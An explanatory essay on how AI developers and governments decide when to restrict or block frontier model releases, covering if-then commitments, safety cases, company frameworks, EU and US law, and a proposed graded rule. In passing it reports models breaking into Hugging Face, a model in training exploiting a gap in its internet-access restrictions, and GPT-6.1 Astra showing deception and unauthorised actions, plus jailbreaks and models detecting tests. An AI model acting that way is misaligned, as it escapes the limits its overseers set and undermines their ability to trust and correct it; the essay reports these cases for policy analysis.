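Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of if-then commitments, explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. A developer names a dangerous ability in advance and promises particular safeguards if a model turns out to have it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays the model. People who expect the ability next year and people who never expect it can accept the same commitment, because the doubters expect to do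 little more than run the tests.

Karnofsky's main example starts from a stated risk, that an AI model could replace the expert adviser someone would need to make a chemical or biological weapon. To make this testable, he describes a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model reaches the capability threshold, which he calls a tripwire, if its advice would give that person a substantial chance (for instance, more than 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must protect the weights from terrorists.

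Nobody can run that experiment, because it would involve releasing a weapon, so testers use substitutes such as written questions or a laboratory trial with a harmless virus. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, only 4 of the 77 novices with AI completed the central tasks. With so few successes, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 13%. If the tripwire were a 10% success rate on those tasks, the trial could not establish whether the models had reached it.

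If a commitment applies only when a model has the ability, the developer can go ahead after such a result. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the safeguards apply once tests suggest the ability is near. Google had a buffer in 2025, called an "early warning alert threshold". *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed this threshold for cyberattacks, and that Google sped up its work on safeguards because a later version might reach the real threshold. Anthropic's rule for Claude Opus 4 had a similar purpose, since it required stronger safeguards when the company couldn't rule out the danger.

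A buffer only moves the difficulty, because a model can also give a doubtful result at the edge of the buffer. Karnofsky accepts that developers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous ability completely. He also thinks if-then commitments suit a few large catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. The flattering GPT-4o update did harm of this gradual kind.

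### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. If a company needs one before it can launch, an inconclusive test counts against the launch. The company with the pathogen model would have to explain why the worrying answers don't matter, or why its safeguards would stop attackers from getting them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arguments: the model lacks the dangerous ability, the safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

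Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured in much this way. Its discussion of misaligned models rests on eight claims, each with its own evidence. One is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Another is that Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent such misalignment from causing a catastrophe if it did exist. A critic can dispute one claim and see how that affects the conclusion.

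The conclusion also depends on which probabilities the words stand for. If "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the remaining risk is 0.02 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.8%. With 5% and 50%, which fit the words about as well, it is 2.5%, about three times as high. The claims can also fail together. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may detect tests more often than it believes, which would weaken several of its arguments at once.

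In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. The company called full safety cases a "north star" but doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because AI systems behave in new ways at each level of ability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover this stage of training but not the use of the finished model.

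Somebody other than the developer also has to be able to reject the argument. thezvi doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. A safety case requires the developer to do the persuading, but the company's own managers may be easy to persuade if they are the audience.

### What the leading developers promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all promise stronger safeguards at certain levels of ability, but when those safeguards apply depends on what each company compares its model with. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology compares a novice using the model with one who has only the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Neither baseline moves when a rival releases a stronger model. Under Meta's policy, which METR also examined, the threshold depends on whether a model would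 "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta's model could stay below it because a rival had already released a dangerous one. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken across the industry if companies measure risk relative to their competitors.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may also loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so does not raise overall risk. Google DeepMind likewise warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

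These clauses have some justification, because a restriction prevents less harm once people can get a similar model elsewhere, but they also make the promises fragile. If four companies each promise to hold back unless a less careful rival is about to overtake them, a fifth company that promises nothing could release all four from their promises. A developer that invokes such a clause should at least have to show that the rival's model exists and has the dangerous ability. Otherwise it would be relaxing its safeguards because of a stated risk that somebody else may be about to do something worse.

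Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, an essay on the thezvi blog, Mowshowitz lists this change among the criticisms made by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a second, weaker framework to satisfy the law, which had no binding rules on internal use.

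In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes risk reports and a list of dated safety goals. One goal was to find jailbreaks in its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. A dated goal is easier to check than a promise of "adequate" safeguards, but this one commits Anthropic to research and does not require it to hold back any model.

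Anthropic has still held back since then by delaying the training of its next model. A company without a pledge can therefore still be cautious, but it is harder to predict because outsiders no longer know which result would make it stop. Amodei still believes that companies can build AI safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to notice if he is wrong.

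OpenAI's promises became stricter after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 18 August the company was rewriting its safety framework, and that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power it needed. On 20 September a model in training found a gap in the restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and has since built a control that can halt the output of its research systems within 35 seconds.

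An OpenAI model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company examines the model and its safeguards together at each stage. This puts more of the burden of proof on the team that wants to proceed. However, the reviewers work for OpenAI. A committee of its foundation's board oversees the process, but no outsider has to agree.

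Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as a pause. A company could have scored 51% by matching the best of its peers on every criterion. The scores predate the 2026 changes and measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do.

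### Who can block a release?

The European Union comes closest to giving an outsider the power to stop a model. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse. Before asking for new safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". This standard requires more than conjecture but less than proof of harm, much like the one European judges applied to antibiotics in animal feed. The Act doesn't require developers to get approval before launch.

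Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice. Those who sign it must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The next level is therefore always defined before a model reaches it, but the developer decides where to set it.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, but it can't use the law to block a release. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. It is harder to show that a company has broken a vague promise, so the law gives developers a reason to write the kind of framework that Calvin criticised. New York's RAISE Act, which mainly requires safety frameworks and incident reports, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

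When the US government wanted Claude Fable 5 withdrawn in June 2026, it used export controls. The order was the most forceful restriction of the year, but it gave no specific details of the danger and came with almost no published evidence. A law written for AI models could require officials to state their reasons and let the developer challenge them.

Amodei has proposed a law under which government agencies or licensed testers would examine the most advanced models. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if they found the risk unacceptable. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that they could also block a model whose abilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in its safeguards. Companies that obeyed the law would still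 be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

The proposals still don't define how much evidence would make a risk "unacceptable", and a small difference in wording could decide most cases. Calvin complained that an earlier, leaked draft bill from Anthropic set an "enormously high bar" for blocking a model. If officials had to prove that a catastrophe was likely, they could rarely act in time, but if they needed only a plausible concern, they could repeat the Fable 5 recall at will.

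### Proposals for grading the evidence

Companies and governments would find it easier to agree on a standard if they graded evidence the same way. In Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI calls for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Most proposals so far cover one kind of evidence each.

After the Fable 5 recall, Anthropic and its partners proposed a common scale that rates jailbreaks by how much ability they give an attacker, how many kinds of request they work on, how easily someone could use them in an attack, and how easily others could discover them. On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak that Amazon found would score close to zero for added ability, because weaker models could do the same work. It would score low for ease of use, because the researchers needed several manual steps, but higher for discoverability, because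 they found it within two days of the launch.

With scores like these, officials might have blocked one type of request and left the rest of the model alone. But a scale can't settle their disagreement with Anthropic about how much ability the jailbreak had unlocked.

Embedded evaluators could help with such disagreements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that outside experts work inside AI companies with access like that of employees, and committed Anthropic to the plan. OpenAI made the same promise. Such evaluators can see which tests a company ran before choosing which to publish, and what happened to staff who objected. They may also judge a company's argument separately from its conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the methods behind Anthropic's August risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

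Thezvi reports that the companies have not given evaluators everything an employee can see, because they want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators also can't stop a launch. They make a company's evidence more credible only if they can publish their disagreements, which can be hard. Anthropic, for example, removed key evidence from METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's research.

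### Pachocki's common limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to agree on limits before the next dangerous ability appears. In his essay of 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argues for measuring general progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of 1 in 4 would have a perplexity of 4. Better predictors have lower perplexity, which researchers usually report as a logarithm.

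PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* gives the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, and below 0.8 more recently. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from about 37% to at least 45%. New skills in mathematics and hacking appeared during this seemingly modest improvement.

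Pachocki proposes that developers promise not to pass an agreed level of perplexity, combined with other measures, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. This is an if-then commitment triggered by general ability. It might catch dangers that a test for pathogens or hacking would miss, because nobody has to guess in advance which dangerous skill will emerge. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he did not suggest a first limit or a date.

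He also acknowledges serious weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* lists. Companies test their models on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare. Reasoning step by step before answering makes a model much more capable but doesn't change its perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near it a tiny improvement could mean a large gain in ability. Outsiders currently can't check OpenAI's figures, which come from the company's own code.

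OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra for its behaviour but planned to train later models from the same base, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Perplexity describes the base model, so the rejected version and a retrained version that OpenAI considered safe to release would have the same perplexity. Companies might use a common limit on perplexity to decide when to slow down, but they would need other evidence to decide whether to release a particular model.

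*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who still thought perplexity was a much better basis for limits than computing power alone, because developers keep learning to do more with the same computers.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on superintelligence that developers could pass only after showing they have sufficient safeguards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The proposal puts the burden of proof on developers, as a safety case does. But they left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την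 υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may set the standards themselves, through a joint body they plan to form by early 2027. Newman and colleagues argue that such bodies aren't independent if the leading developers pay for nearly everything, and that governments, universities and civil society should help set the thresholds, as outsiders do for food and medicines. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Amodei runs the company that is winning the race.

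### Five restrictions compared

These are the main restrictions of 2025 and 2026 for which the public knows both the reasons and the outcome.

| Model | Basis | Form | Length | What eased or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic could not rule out help with biological weapons | General access with stricter safeguards | No end date | Tests clearing the model would have allowed weaker safeguards |
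| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's tests showed exceptional skill at attacking software | Restricted access | Nine weeks until a public version | Stronger safeguards, in Claude Fable 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Amazon's unpublished report of a jailbreak | Export controls, after which Anthropic shut the model off for everyone | 19 days | A new classifier and government tests |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber ability, then found it | Limits on internal work, then restricted access to the full cyber abilities | Under four weeks before release; the access limit remained | Safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient |
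| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's tests found deception and unauthorised actions | No release | Permanent, though a successor followed in about seven weeks | Retraining, in GPT-6.2 Astra |

In four of the five cases, the developer first acted on its own tests. Restrictions mostly eased because the developer improved the safeguards or retrained the model, and rarely because someone showed that the original worry was mistaken. A developer that wants to lift a restriction may therefore do better to improve its safeguards than to keep arguing about the danger.

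### A graded rule

The following rule is a synthesis of the arguments and cases so far, and no company or government has adopted it in this form.

1. Weak evidence, such as a credible warning or an inconclusive test, justifies an investigation and limits that are cheap and easy to reverse.
2. A costly or lasting limit needs a demonstrated capability or harm that someone independent has confirmed.
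3. If the possible loss is extreme and nobody could undo it, a costly limit may come before that confirmation.
4. Every limit has a review date and a stated condition for lifting it.

The break-even calculation implies that more expensive limits require better evidence. The review date matters because costs add up over time. A limit that costs $5 million a month is cheap for one month, but it costs $120 million over two years.

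The restrictions on Claude Opus 4 fit the rule well, except that they had no review date. The evidence was doubtful, the classifiers blocked a narrow range of questions, and Anthropic's policy described what would make the classifiers unnecessary.

Withholding Mythos Preview deprived the public of much more, so the decision needed independent confirmation. The UK AI Security Institute provided some when it tested the model and found that it could complete a simulated attack on a company network. The report that Anthropic promised within 90 days could have served as a review if Anthropic had said beforehand which results would change its policy.

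The Fable 5 recall is the clearest failure. The jailbreak report justified only a light, temporary limit, yet the government imposed a burdensome one without publishing a demonstration of unusual abilities. To claim the exception for extreme losses, officials would have had to explain how the jailbreak could lead to such a loss. Because the order didn't specify the danger, Anthropic couldn't have learned from it what would count as a fix.

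OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra came in the order the rule recommends. The company first limited its own staff while the evidence was uncertain, then restricted the most dangerous abilities for longer once it had found them. However, OpenAI made that finding itself, and the British institute published its worrying results only after the release.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra permanently on internal evidence alone is a difficult case, because requiring a company to get outside confirmation before holding back its own product would discourage caution. But the restriction counts as minor even though it was permanent, since customers still had GPT-6 Astra and got a successor within weeks. OpenAI did less well on the condition for release, because it published no scores for the rejected model.

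### Objections to the rule

People who distrust restrictions can object that weak evidence is always available, because a rival, an investor or a nervous official can produce a warning, and that small limits add up. If a developer added 20 blocks and each refused a different 0.5% of harmless requests, users would have 10% of their harmless requests refused, though each block would seem minor. Reviewers should therefore assess the combined effect of all the limits on users.

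The exception for extreme losses could also come to cover nearly every case, since almost anyone can imagine a path from a capable model to a catastrophe. Gardiner's requirement that the outcome be realistic helps limit this. The official should have to describe the steps that lead to the loss and the evidence for each, and an outside panel could check that description in days, well before a full trial could be completed. Much would still depend on who has the power to decide. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. A right of appeal would partly address his complaint, if judges could hear the case within days.

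People who favour precaution can reply that independent confirmation often comes too late, as the results of the laboratory trial with novices did. Evaluators already working inside a company could confirm a result faster than outsiders who have to ask for access. Without such evaluators, demanding independent evidence would protect companies that let no outsider examine their models.

Supporters of safety cases object more fundamentally that the rule still requires someone to demonstrate danger, when the developer should have to demonstrate safety. Their objection is strongest for irreversible steps. A developer should have to make a safety case before publishing the weights of a model with possible catastrophic uses, or before training that might produce a system it can't control.

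Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Greg Casar, a member of Congress, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed going further, with a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Such a ban would have no review date, and its supporters could argue that a date would only give companies something to lobby for. But officials could set a demanding condition for lifting the ban, such as proof that people can control the system, and renew the ban at every review until someone met it.
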